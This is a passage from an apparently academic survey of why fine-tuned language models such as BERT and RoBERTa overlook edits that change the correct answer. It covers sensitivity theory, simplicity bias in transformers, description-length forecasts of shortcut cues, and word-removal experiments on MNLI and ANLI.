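In the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", replacing one adjective makes almost no difference to the sentiment, because the other adjectives make a positive replacement much more likely. Only a larger change would make the review negative, so its block sensitivity is 0.93. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scores 1.88 because its sentiment can be reversed in three separate places, for instance by changing "funny" to "bleak".

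Hahn and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of 15 tasks, using one pretrained model to suggest replacements and, for most tasks, RoBERTa to label the results. Sensitivity was low for judging whether a review is positive. It was highest for RTE, a small NLI dataset, and for tests of recognising paraphrases and working out what a pronoun refers to. In one RTE item, the premise describes Steve Jobs resigning from Apple after a dispute, and the hypothesis is that he worked for Apple. The researchers found five separate places where a change could undo the entailment, such as replacing "Apple" with "Google" in the hypothesis.

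The estimates could have reflected RoBERTa's own instability, so Hahn and colleagues asked people to label samples of the edited sentences. With the human labels, the estimated sensitivity was somewhat lower for RTE but still much higher than for film reviews.

Sensitivity also predicted which tasks were hard for simple models. A classifier that averages word vectors can't represent a function of very high block sensitivity, however long the text, because each word contributes only a small part of the average. Across the tasks, the correlation between sensitivity and improvement over always choosing the most common label was −0.71 for such a classifier and −0.82 for an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, without pretraining. RoBERTa showed no correlation. Hahn and colleagues conjecture that pretraining teaches a model sensitive operations useful for many tasks, so fine-tuning needs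 to add only an insensitive classifier on top.

The LSTM was no more accurate than guessing on RTE, so it had failed to learn the task. Its block sensitivity was about 0.5 for every input, far below what the task required, which looks like an extreme case of undersensitivity. BERT's errors on SQuAD are more puzzling because BERT answered most questions correctly.

Annotation artefacts in a dataset may explain how a model can be both accurate and insensitive. Hahn and colleagues expect these artefacts to reduce a task's sensitivity, because they make the labels agree more often with the output of a simple word-based classifier. Training would then put little pressure on a model biased towards insensitive functions to learn a more sensitive one, and the model could still score well on a test with the same artefacts.

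### Do transformers prefer insensitive functions?

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, looked for such a bias before and after training. They first took untrained transformers and LSTMs with random weights and measured how often flipping a random bit in the input string changed the output. If every Boolean function were equally likely, the output would change about half the time. Both kinds of network were less sensitive than this, and transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs.

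Next they trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. Random labels provide no information about the labels of other strings, so a trained network's sensitivity shows which of the many functions that fit the data it tends to learn. Both kinds started out insensitive and became more sensitive during training. By the time they fitted every example, the transformers had learned much less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

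This preference can be an advantage. When the label was the parity of four bits out of 40, transformers learned the rule and applied it to new strings, while LSTMs memorised the training data and did little better than guessing on new strings. When the label was the parity of all 40 bits, the LSTMs succeeded and the transformers struggled to fit even the training data.

The evidence is weaker for language. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs to classify film reviews, and measured sensitivity by replacing each word with random ones and counting how often the predicted label changed. Both again became more sensitive during training, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. The researchers report this as a negative result for their hypothesis. But *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports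 that transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs and several other networks on both vision and language tasks.

To judge whether a model is undersensitive, comparing its sensitivity with what the task requires matters more than comparing it with an LSTM's. Both studies measured responses to random changes, whether or not the change altered the right answer, so a low score could mean that the model rightly ignored irrelevant changes or that it missed relevant ones. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that lower sensitivity went with greater robustness, but this doesn't settle which it is, given La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's criticism of robustness tests.

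The finding that sensitivity grows during training is more useful, because it suggests that longer training might reduce a model's undersensitivity. But the model could also become more sensitive to the wrong words. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that more sensitive models tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy on the film reviews.

### Why sensitive functions are hard to reach

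In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute the bias to the shape of the loss. A transformer can represent parity in principle, so the difficulty must be in finding the right parameters. They proved that for long inputs, these parameters lie in a sharp minimum, where the loss is low but rises steeply if the parameters change even slightly.

Attention averages information from many tokens, so changing one of n tokens usually changes the average by an amount of order 1/n. To compute parity, the network must turn this tiny difference into the opposite answer. It can do so through layer normalisation, which divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. If the standard deviation is almost zero, this greatly magnifies small differences. But keeping it that close to zero requires parameters so finely tuned that a slight change to them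 destroys the effect.

To measure sharpness, Hahn and Rofin shift all the parameters slightly in a random direction and take the mean squared change in the output. For a wide transformer whose outputs are 1 and −1, the theorem implies that on very long inputs, approximately,

sharpness ≥ s(f) / n.

For parity, s(f) = n, so the bound is 1 at any length. For majority, the bound shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer, and for copying one bit it is 1/n. The theorem therefore predicts difficulty when the number of decisive tokens grows in proportion to input length, but not when a single token in a fixed position decides the answer, because the network can learn to focus its attention on that position.

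In experiments with inputs of up to 30 bits, sharpness rose with input length for parity but was far lower and changed little for the other functions. In an experiment more relevant to edits, Hahn and Rofin chose random functions of ten bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and had the trained models label all 1,024. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and the difference was greatest with the smallest training sets.

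A transformer with little evidence about an input thus tends to give it the same label as its neighbours. Ordinary language datasets contain few minimal pairs, so a fine-tuned model may often have little evidence about whether a small edit changes the answer, and this bias would make it more likely to keep the original one. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from random functions of ten bits, which are very different from questions about Wikipedia.

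Working in steps removes the difficulty. If a transformer writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each new result depends only on the previous result and the next bit. Each step has low sensitivity, even though the whole calculation has maximum sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low with this method, even for inputs of about 300 bits. A language model that writes out its reasoning could benefit in the same way if one of its steps checks the changed word.

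### Inputs where no single change matters

An average can hide large differences between inputs, so Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied the whole sensitivity profile, which is the number of inputs with each sensitivity value. In the three-bit examples, majority has two inputs with a sensitivity of 0, whereas copying and parity have none.

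They proved that a transformer with random weights will, with probability 1, have many inputs of zero sensitivity once the inputs are long enough. On such an input, no change to a single bit makes any difference. If the transformer has L layers and vectors of D numbers, the guaranteed number of these inputs at length N is

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5).

For long inputs, a Boolean function chosen at random has only about a 63% chance of having even one input of zero sensitivity. Insensitive functions are therefore uncommon, so the result reflects a bias in transformers.

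The theorem rules out both parity and copying the first bit, because neither function has any inputs of zero sensitivity. Kövér and colleagues nevertheless trained transformers that learned to copy the first bit reliably at moderate lengths. Both results can hold because the theorem applies only beyond some unknown length. For a transformer the size of BERT Large, which has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, the formula would guarantee more than 10²⁷ zero-sensitivity inputs at a length of 50. There are only about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, so the guarantee must begin at a greater length.

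Parity is also learnable when inputs are short enough. Hahn and Rofin trained dozens of transformers that computed the parity of 25 bits. We can't use a theory about very long inputs to predict whether changing one name in a twelve-word question will change BERT's output, even if the input also includes a paragraph.

The theorem concerns random weights, but Kövér and colleagues found in experiments that the bias persisted after training. They argue that training is unlikely to find functions that almost no parameter settings produce. This argument is reasonable for a network that starts from random weights, but a language model starts fine-tuning from pretrained weights, which may already favour some sensitive functions.

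### When the data favour the simpler function

A model can also learn an insensitive function because its training data contain errors. Suppose the correct label is 1 for the input 111 and 0 for every other string of three bits. Noise flips each bit with a probability of 30% before the learner sees the input, but the label stays the same. When the learner sees 111, the chance that the original was also 111 is 0.7³, or 34%. The most accurate rule on the noisy data is therefore to ignore the input and always answer 0, even though this is wrong for 111 on clean data.

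Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, show that this is typical. For random functions of many bits, the best rule for noisy inputs is on average less sensitive than the function that produced the labels. They trained transformers on noisy data from thousands of random functions that depended on only a few bits. The transformers predicted new noisy data nearly as well as possible but usually failed to learn the correct function. They did learn some parity and majority functions, which are themselves the best rules for noisy inputs.

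In most of these cases, the data favoured the simpler rule, so the failures don't show that transformers have a bias of their own. To separate the effect of the data from any such bias, Peters and colleagues chose a function for which a much less sensitive rule predicted the noisy labels about as well. A learner without a preference could have learned either, but the transformers moved towards the less sensitive rule. When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, the transformers could learn the correct function, but only if the reward was about the right size. LSTMs also failed, because they memorised the training data.

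This is the clearest demonstration that a preference for low sensitivity can make a transformer miss changes that matter. But Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the effect requires fairly high rates of noise, which may not occur in natural data. They studied only random bit flips and left open whether errors and variation in real text would have the same effect.

### From an average to a particular word

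If transformers do prefer insensitive functions of text, we could expect a fine-tuned model to respond to fewer edits than it should, especially on tasks such as NLI, where many different edits change the answer. This prediction is tentative, because Hahn and Rofin warn that their results do not by themselves have implications for real-world generalisation. An insensitive model will still do well on tasks where few edits change the answer.

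Predicting whether a model will be sensitive to a particular word is harder still. A function that copies the first of three bits and one that copies the third both have an average sensitivity of 1, although each ignores the bit that the other depends on. More generally, rearranging the positions of the bits never changes a function's average sensitivity or its sensitivity profile. A bias based only on these quantities can't favour one position over another, so it can't explain why BERT relied on "renamed" and not on "Fort Caroline".

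Average sensitivity can also be misleading about the comparison that BERT failed to make. Suppose a question and a passage each contain a ten-bit name, and the question is answerable only if the names match. When they match, changing any of the 20 bits changes the answer. But two random names match only once in 1,024 cases, so the average sensitivity over all inputs is about 0.04. By this measure, comparing names is far simpler than copying a single bit. The average would be much higher for realistic questions, which usually name something in the passage. This is why Hahn and colleagues averaged over plausible text instead of all possible strings.

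Some tasks depend heavily on one word. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) discusses a graph-search task in which changing one target token in the query completely changes the output. Average sensitivity over all tokens gives the target the same weight as any other token, so a model could have the right average while responding to the wrong token.

A bias towards low sensitivity also doesn't explain why some models, such as the image model that Mudrakarta and colleagues studied, are oversensitive too. A model biased towards stable answers should keep its answer after harmless edits as well as serious ones, whereas reliance on a few features explains both undersensitivity and oversensitivity.

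The preference Shah and colleagues found is therefore the better starting point for predicting which edits a model will ignore, because it distinguishes between features. So far, it has been easiest to study in artificial data, where researchers decide how many cuts each feature needs to separate the classes. For a real word, they would have to measure how simple the cue is for the pretrained model before fine-tuning.

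## Can one forecast which cue a model will adopt?

Researchers can forecast which cue a model will adopt when they already have two cues in mind. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that which of two cues a fine-tuned model uses depends on how easily it can extract each after pretraining, and on how many fine-tuning examples show that the less reliable cue can fail.

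BERT failed on the subject–object swaps in HANS, although researchers had recovered who did what to whom from its internal vectors with more than 90% accuracy. One possible explanation is that the right feature was available to BERT, but word overlap was easier to extract.

### Measuring how easy a cue is to learn

They compared features using minimum description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same list of sentences, but only the sender knows which ones contain a certain feature. The sender has to transmit a label for each sentence, using as few bits as possible in total. If the receiver's model gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.15 bits when p is 90%.

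Online coding is a practical way to estimate the total. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. There is no trained model for the first block, so every possible label gets the same probability. Both sides then train identical models on the first block and use them to encode the second. They train again on the first two blocks to encode the third, and so on until the receiver has every label. The total is

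L = t₁ log₂ C − Σᵢ log₂ p(block i + 1 | θᵢ),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, C is the number of possible labels, and θᵢ contains the model's parameters after training on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Encoding the first 100 takes 100 bits. If the feature is easy to learn, the model might give the correct label a probability of 90% on the next 100 and 99% on the remaining 800, for a total of about 127 bits. If the feature is harder and the probabilities are 60% and 80%, the total is about 431 bits. Even if the model eventually detected both features equally well, the code would still be longer for the second because the model needed more examples to learn it.

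Voita and Titov introduced this use of description length in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recounts that critics had objected to judging a model's internal vectors by the accuracy of a classifier trained on them. High accuracy might show only that the classifier had learned the task, not that the vectors already encoded the answer.

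Lovering and colleagues compare how easily the two features can be learned using the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t), where s is the shortcut and t is the target feature that determines the label. A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to learn. In the example above, if the shortcut is the easy feature, the ratio is 127/431, or about 0.29. They updated all the model's parameters when measuring the code lengths, so their forecast requires some training, although not on the final task.

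### A contest between two cues

Their first test used an LSTM without pretraining and sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. At first, all 200,000 training sequences contained either both the shortcut and the target or neither, so both predicted the label equally well. The researchers then replaced up to half of the sequences with anti-shortcut examples, which contained a 2 but not the target.

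When the target was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the LSTM made no errors on new anti-shortcut examples even when such examples made up only 0.1% of the training data. The ratio was about 0.001 when the target was whether the first and last numbers were equal, and the LSTM still failed when anti-shortcut examples made up a large share of the training data. The code for this second target was almost 400,000 bits long, twice as long as guessing would have produced, because models trained on the early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes on later ones.

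For the main test, they generated 20 datasets of English sentences and fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether each sentence was grammatical. In one dataset, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the shortcut in place.

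For each dataset, they found the smallest share of anti-shortcut examples that a model needed to perform almost perfectly. The easier the target was relative to the shortcut, the smaller this share tended to be. The rank correlation between the ratio and the required share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. If the target was easier than the shortcut, a model could learn to use the target without any anti-shortcut examples.

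These are fairly strong correlations for a measurement made before fine-tuning on the task. But each was calculated from only 20 datasets built from three grammatical constructions, and for RoBERTa the shortcut's code length alone predicted the required share almost as well as the ratio did. Lovering and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't show extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by giving a model extra training that makes a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model needs fewer anti-shortcut examples.

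The pattern also appears in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own output. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive or negative tone, depending on a feature of the prompt. In one task, the correct tone was positive after "film" and negative after "movie", but the word "A" at the start of the prompt was a shortcut to the positive tone.

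The ratio for this task was 0.65, and the model needed 1% anti-shortcut prompts to earn a high reward on new ones. A task with a ratio of 0.57 needed 5%. When the target was whether the prompt's opening words contained an even number of spaces, the ratio was 0.19 and the model needed 50%. The tasks with the easiest targets needed none. Training never included prompts with the target but not the shortcut, and results on these were mixed, so a model that stops relying on a shortcut may not have learned the right rule. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature.

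### When every shortcut works

Real datasets offer several shortcuts at once. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three in extractive reading comprehension. A model can look for the answer in the first sentence of the passage, look in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, or pick the only name, date or other entity of the type the question requires. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that all three shortcuts can answer, then tested the models on questions that only one can answer.

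On SQuAD 1.1 (the original SQuAD) and NaturalQuestions, another reading-comprehension dataset, both models did best on questions where answer position was the only shortcut that worked. They also did better where only one of the other shortcuts worked than where none did, which suggests that they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

For multiple-choice questions, Shinoda and colleagues compared two shortcuts. One was to choose the option that shared the largest proportion of its words with the passage and question. The other was to choose an option containing the word most strongly associated with correct options, as measured by the z-statistic. That word was "and" in RACE, a set of exam questions, and "a" in ReClor, a test of logical reasoning. By the end of training, both models relied more on the word than on the overlap.

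To see whether code lengths could explain these preferences, they encoded the answers to questions for which only one shortcut worked. A shorter code means the questions were easier to learn. The lengths are in thousands of bits and comparable only within a dataset, because the datasets differ in size.

| Dataset | Shortcut that works | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
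| | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions | Answer position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Word–label correlation | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| | Lexical overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor | Word–label correlation | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| | Lexical overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The clearest difference is on RACE. Encoding the answers to 3,000 four-option questions by guessing would take 6,000 bits. The word shortcut reduced this to 520 bits for BERT, while lexical overlap reduced it only to 4,160. On ReClor, overlap barely reduced the 600 bits that guessing would take.

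The forecast is wrong for RoBERTa on SQuAD 1.1. Word matching has a shorter code than answer position (3.73 against 4.22), but RoBERTa still preferred answer position. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may be better than BERT at learning to match words, which could explain the short code for word matching but not the preference for answer position.

A likelier explanation is that the code length measures how easy the questions are to answer by any method. A question that shares many words with the sentence containing the answer is also easier for a model that reads the passage properly. RoBERTa could therefore have produced a short code without relying on word matching. Lovering and colleagues avoided much of this problem by measuring how easily a model could detect the feature itself.

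Even the successful forecast for BERT on SQuAD 1.1 is weak evidence, because the code lengths for position (4.65) and word matching (4.94) differ by only 0.29, and the larger of their standard deviations across five runs is 0.24.

### How many counterexamples a model needs

Shinoda and colleagues also varied the share of anti-shortcut examples in BERT's training data to find the share at which BERT scored equally well on shortcut and anti-shortcut questions. That share was 70% for answer position on SQuAD. On RACE, it was 80% for the word shortcut and 90% for lexical overlap. For word matching and type matching on SQuAD, BERT did better on the shortcut questions at almost every share.

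They conclude that shortcuts that are easier to learn require a smaller share of anti-shortcut examples. This seems to contradict Lovering and colleagues, who found that such shortcuts require more. But Lovering and colleagues' criterion was almost perfect performance, while this study's was equal scores, which don't guarantee that a model has stopped using the cue.

If 70% of the answers lie outside the first sentence, position is still informative, but it now often points away from the first sentence. A model that learns about position easily may learn this too. Consistent with this, BERT got worse on shortcut questions when more anti-shortcut examples were added beyond the point of equal scores. The questions that word matching can solve, however, are probably easier anyway, so a gap in scores could remain even if BERT had stopped using that shortcut.

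The two studies therefore imply opposite ways to prevent a model from learning a shortcut. Lovering and colleagues' criterion is more relevant to undersensitivity because it requires the model to get the right answer when the shortcut points to the wrong one.

### What a model learns first

If a model adopts the cue it can learn most easily, it should be possible to identify that cue early in training. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether models learn shortcuts first. They made two versions of thousands of SQuAD questions, one with a shortcut and one that required the model to recognise a paraphrase.

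In one of their examples, the question is "When did Luther graduate?" The full passage gives two dates, so a model has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree" to find the answer, 1506. In the shortcut version, the researchers removed the sentence with the other date, so a model can find the answer from the word "when" alone.

BERT reached an F1 score of 90% after 250 steps on training questions with this kind of shortcut, and after 350 on questions without it. It also needed less capacity for the shortcut questions. When the researchers masked part of its last hidden layer, 96 units were enough to reach 91% on these questions, compared with 384 on the others. Some of this difference may come from the shorter passages, which contain fewer wrong answers.

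A high proportion of shortcut questions also made models worse at the harder ones. BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model from before BERT, scored 69% on paraphrase questions when trained only on those, but 55% when 90% of its training questions had the shortcut. Lai and colleagues suggest that once a model can answer most of its training questions, the few that remain put little pressure on it to learn anything more sophisticated. This is essentially gradient starvation, although they did not measure gradients.

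The first cue a model learns isn't always the one it ends up using. In Shinoda and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, the models relied more on lexical overlap at first, but later relied more on a word associated with correct answers, such as "and" in RACE. A forecast based on the first few steps would therefore have picked the wrong cue. The researchers suggest that attention may let a pretrained model compare words from the start, whereas it needs hundreds of steps to learn the association with "and".

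### Same data, different rules

Even the same model trained on the same data can learn different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the output layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI questions, but their accuracy on the subject–object swaps in HANS ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19%.

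The BERT model in the original HANS study got none of these swaps right, partly through bad luck. Another run with the same data might have got more than half right. The overlap rule was still a good forecast on average, since most runs scored well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Accuracy was much more predictable for some edits than for others. No run scored above 4% on passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not entail "The senators helped the managers". For sentences such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which does not entail "The doctors saw the manager", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. From the data and the pretrained model, one could therefore be quite definite in forecasting failure on passives, but for many other edits one could give only a probability.

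In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found some structure in this variation. They took pairs of the same 100 models and measured the MNLI loss along the straight line between the two models' parameters. If the loss rises to form a barrier, the two models are in different basins of the loss surface.

The models fell into two groups. The 12 models in the smaller group behaved as if they ignored word order. They averaged 9.6% on the HANS sentences that contradict the overlap rule, compared with 30.1% for the others, although the two groups differed by only half a percentage point on MNLI. The larger group tended to rely on the narrower HANS rule about complete phrases and clauses. The two groups should therefore be insensitive to different edits.

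Among models trained to recognise duplicate questions, those near the middle of either group stayed there as training continued, while some near the boundary moved. Juneja and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this to predict a model's final rule early in fine-tuning, though not before it begins.

The shape of the loss surface around a single model was a less useful predictor. Shinoda and colleagues found that models using the preferred shortcuts tended to lie in flatter and deeper parts of the loss surface, and suggested this as a reason for the preference. But Juneja and colleagues found that sharpness poorly predicted how well a model did on HANS.

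Pretraining can also change which cue a model adopts. RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer, did much better than BERT on the HANS overlap sentences and showed no clear groups. Warstadt and colleagues found in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) that models learn useful linguistic features early in pretraining, but need far more data before they prefer them to superficial ones.

Further training after pretraining can reverse a model's preference between features. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave two versions of GPT-3 prompts containing 16 examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. On MNLI, the original version tended to use superficial features such as lexical overlap, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to use entailment. A forecast based only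 on the examples in the prompt could not have predicted both results.

### From a cue to a set of edits

A forecast of which cue a model will adopt also predicts which edits will not change the model's output, namely those that leave the cue intact. These edits differ from cue to cue.

For the question about Luther's graduation, a model that relied only on the type of answer required should still answer "1506" when "graduate" becomes "marry", but not when "When" becomes "Where". A model that relied only on answer position should ignore both edits. A model that relied on word matching should keep its answer only as long as the same sentence of the passage remained the best match. Researchers could make these edits and see which forecast was right.

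None of these studies included such a test. Shinoda and colleagues compared scores on different questions, and McCoy, Min and Linzen compared scores on categories of sentence pairs. Lai and colleagues used matched questions, but both versions have the same correct answer, so a model should answer both the same way.

Lovering and colleagues came closest, because some of their sentences differ by only one word, as in "wound" and "wounds". They reported error rates for groups of sentences, not for pairs. But these rates still imply a minimum level of undersensitivity. Let e₁ be the share of anti-shortcut sentences that a model wrongly accepts, and e₂ the share of grammatical sentences that it wrongly rejects. If we made pairs that were typical of the two groups, then

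share of pairs in which the model accepts both sentences ≥ e₁ − e₂.

Lovering and colleagues found that e₂ was generally low, so whenever e₁ was high, the model would have ignored most edits of this kind. This is good indirect evidence that the ratio of code lengths can predict undersensitivity, but it doesn't show which individual edits a model will ignore. A full test would also have to remove the shortcut while keeping the sentence grammatical, to check that the model responds to the cue it supposedly relies on. The researchers couldn't easily produce such sentences in their English datasets.

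There is still no general method for forecasting which cue a model will adopt. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that researchers still choose an architecture or training method to suit a dataset largely by trial and error, and that more principled approaches have worked only in toy settings.

For the Fort Caroline error, one of the two quantities, the share of anti-shortcut examples, is easy to estimate. About a third of the questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable, and 21% of a sample of these contained a swapped name, number or date, so such examples would make up roughly 7% of the data. In Cruz and colleagues' very different experiments, that share would have been enough when the ratio was 0.57 but not when it was 0.19.

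Completing the forecast requires measuring how many bits BERT needs to learn whether the name in a question fits the passage, and how many it needs to learn whether the other words do. A low ratio of the second number to the first would predict that 7% was too little. None of these studies measured this ratio, and inferring it from BERT's mistakes would make the explanation circular.

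## Do cues in the data predict which edits change nothing?

Cues in the data predict which kinds of edit are likely to leave a model's output unchanged, but they poorly predict how it will respond to a particular edit. Models trained on data full of cues respond to most changes to the rest of the input even when a strong cue stays in place, yet a similar model can fail to respond to a "not" almost every time.

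The table compares the three explanations' predictions for edits that change the correct answer. "Keeps" means the model gives its old answer, which is now wrong.

| Edit | Lexical cues | Gradient starvation | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one word and leave a strong cue in place | Keeps | Keeps, if the word usually appeared with the cue in training | Keeps |
| Rewrite everything except the cue | Keeps | Keeps, if the rest usually agreed with the cue in training | Probably changes |
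| Change the cue itself, where it is a single word | Changes | Changes | Keeps |
| Change one word in an input without the cue | No prediction | Keeps, if the word usually appeared with the cue in training | Keeps |

All three explanations predict an error when one word changes and a strong cue remains. Swapping "Fort Caroline" for "Robert Oppenheimer" is roughly this kind of edit, because "renamed", "Spanish" and "attack" all stayed in the question. We therefore can't tell from BERT's failure which explanation is right.

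Rewriting everything except the cue is more informative. Suppose a premise about a man playing a guitar is changed to one about a man taking a nap. A model that relies on the word "sleeping" in the hypothesis should give the same output as before, whereas a model that responds too weakly to single words should change its output. If only the cue is replaced, the first model's output should change and the second's should not.

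The lexical-cue and gradient-starvation explanations can be distinguished only in sentences where the cue is absent. If gradient starvation kept a model from learning "empty" because the word usually appeared with "nobody", the model should also overlook "empty" in sentences without "nobody", whereas the lexical-cue explanation makes no prediction about those sentences.

The low-sensitivity column is the least certain, because that bias concerns an average over all words.

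### Removing words from MNLI

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the cue explanation on eight large language models and several fine-tuned encoders, including RoBERTa, by removing whole classes of words from the input. Four of the large models had open weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3. The researchers queried the other four, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, through a cloud service in November 2026.

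They compared MNLI with ANLI, an NLI dataset whose annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models, which leaves fewer cues. Their measure, retention, is the percentage of its above-chance performance that a model keeps:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s_pert is the score on the damaged input, s_clean is the score on the original and c is the score expected from guessing. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8% without nouns. Guessing among three labels gives 33.3%, so

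R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) ≈ 72.

When nouns were removed, the systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, with OLMo keeping 68% on MNLI at 7 billion parameters and 70% at 32 billion.

Damaged input also pushes models towards a single answer. Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of the MNLI items with the nouns removed. For the large models that returned scores, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score across all items before picking the highest. The correction raised DeepSeek's retention from 22% to 49%. Mistral returned no scores, so its uncorrected retention of 36%, the lowest figure on MNLI, is probably an underestimate.

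Grok, which reasons before answering, was the exception. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. This is one model, tested on 400 items per task without the correction, so we can't conclude that reasoning removes the difference between the datasets.

### Memory or cues

MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have kept their accuracy by memorizing it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways. In the first, Qwen had to predict a masked word in each item. It was right 43% to 70% of the time on tasks with two sentences, but it could often copy the word from the other sentence. When the word appeared nowhere else in the item, it was right 23% to 35% of the time, and did about as well on ANLI as on MNLI.

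They then used the larger OLMo to measure the probability of each item's least likely words. The items from the first two rounds of ANLI looked the most familiar, probably because their premises came from Wikipedia.

Finally, they searched the public training data of OLMo's previous version for exact 13-word sequences. They found 21% of MNLI's premises there, compared with 72% and 71% for the first two rounds of ANLI. The models had therefore probably seen more of the source text for ANLI, where they lost more, than for MNLI.

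Seeing an item's premise in training didn't help models on that item either. In 80 comparisons between items whose premises were in the training data and items whose premises weren't, only seven differences were statistically reliable, and they went in both directions. We would expect about four by chance. These checks can miss paraphrased copies of the dataset, and the training data for most of the models isn't public, so memorisation may still play some part.

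The cue explanation fit the results better, at least for some models. Like Gururangan and colleagues, the researchers split MNLI into easy items, which a hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones. Removing nouns reduced accuracy less on easy items than on hard ones. The difference was 7.5 percentage points for the larger OLMo, 4.0 for the smaller one and 2.0 for Qwen. When only nouns and verbs remained, accuracy fell 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones. That edit removes function words such as "not" and "never", which are among MNLI's strongest cues.

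The other models did not show this pattern clearly. Muse Glimmer showed the advantage for easy items only when the researchers removed verbs or shuffled the words. DeepSeek showed it only when they removed the premise, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones when they removed the nouns, the opposite of what the cue explanation predicts. The classifier may have missed the cues these models use, such as word overlap, or the models may have memorised part of MNLI.

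### New items with and without cues

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses for 168 items under MNLI's original instructions and for 148 under instructions that prohibited the best-known cues. The remaining 52 items paired different versions of real Wikipedia sentences. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which the labels agreed.

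The instructions worked as intended. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free ones.

The table shows retention on the new items, in per cent.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
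|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

All eight models kept more on the MNLI-style items when the nouns were missing. The order reversed for all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs. Memorisation can't explain this, because the items were new. We should expect the reversal if the useful cues were function words.

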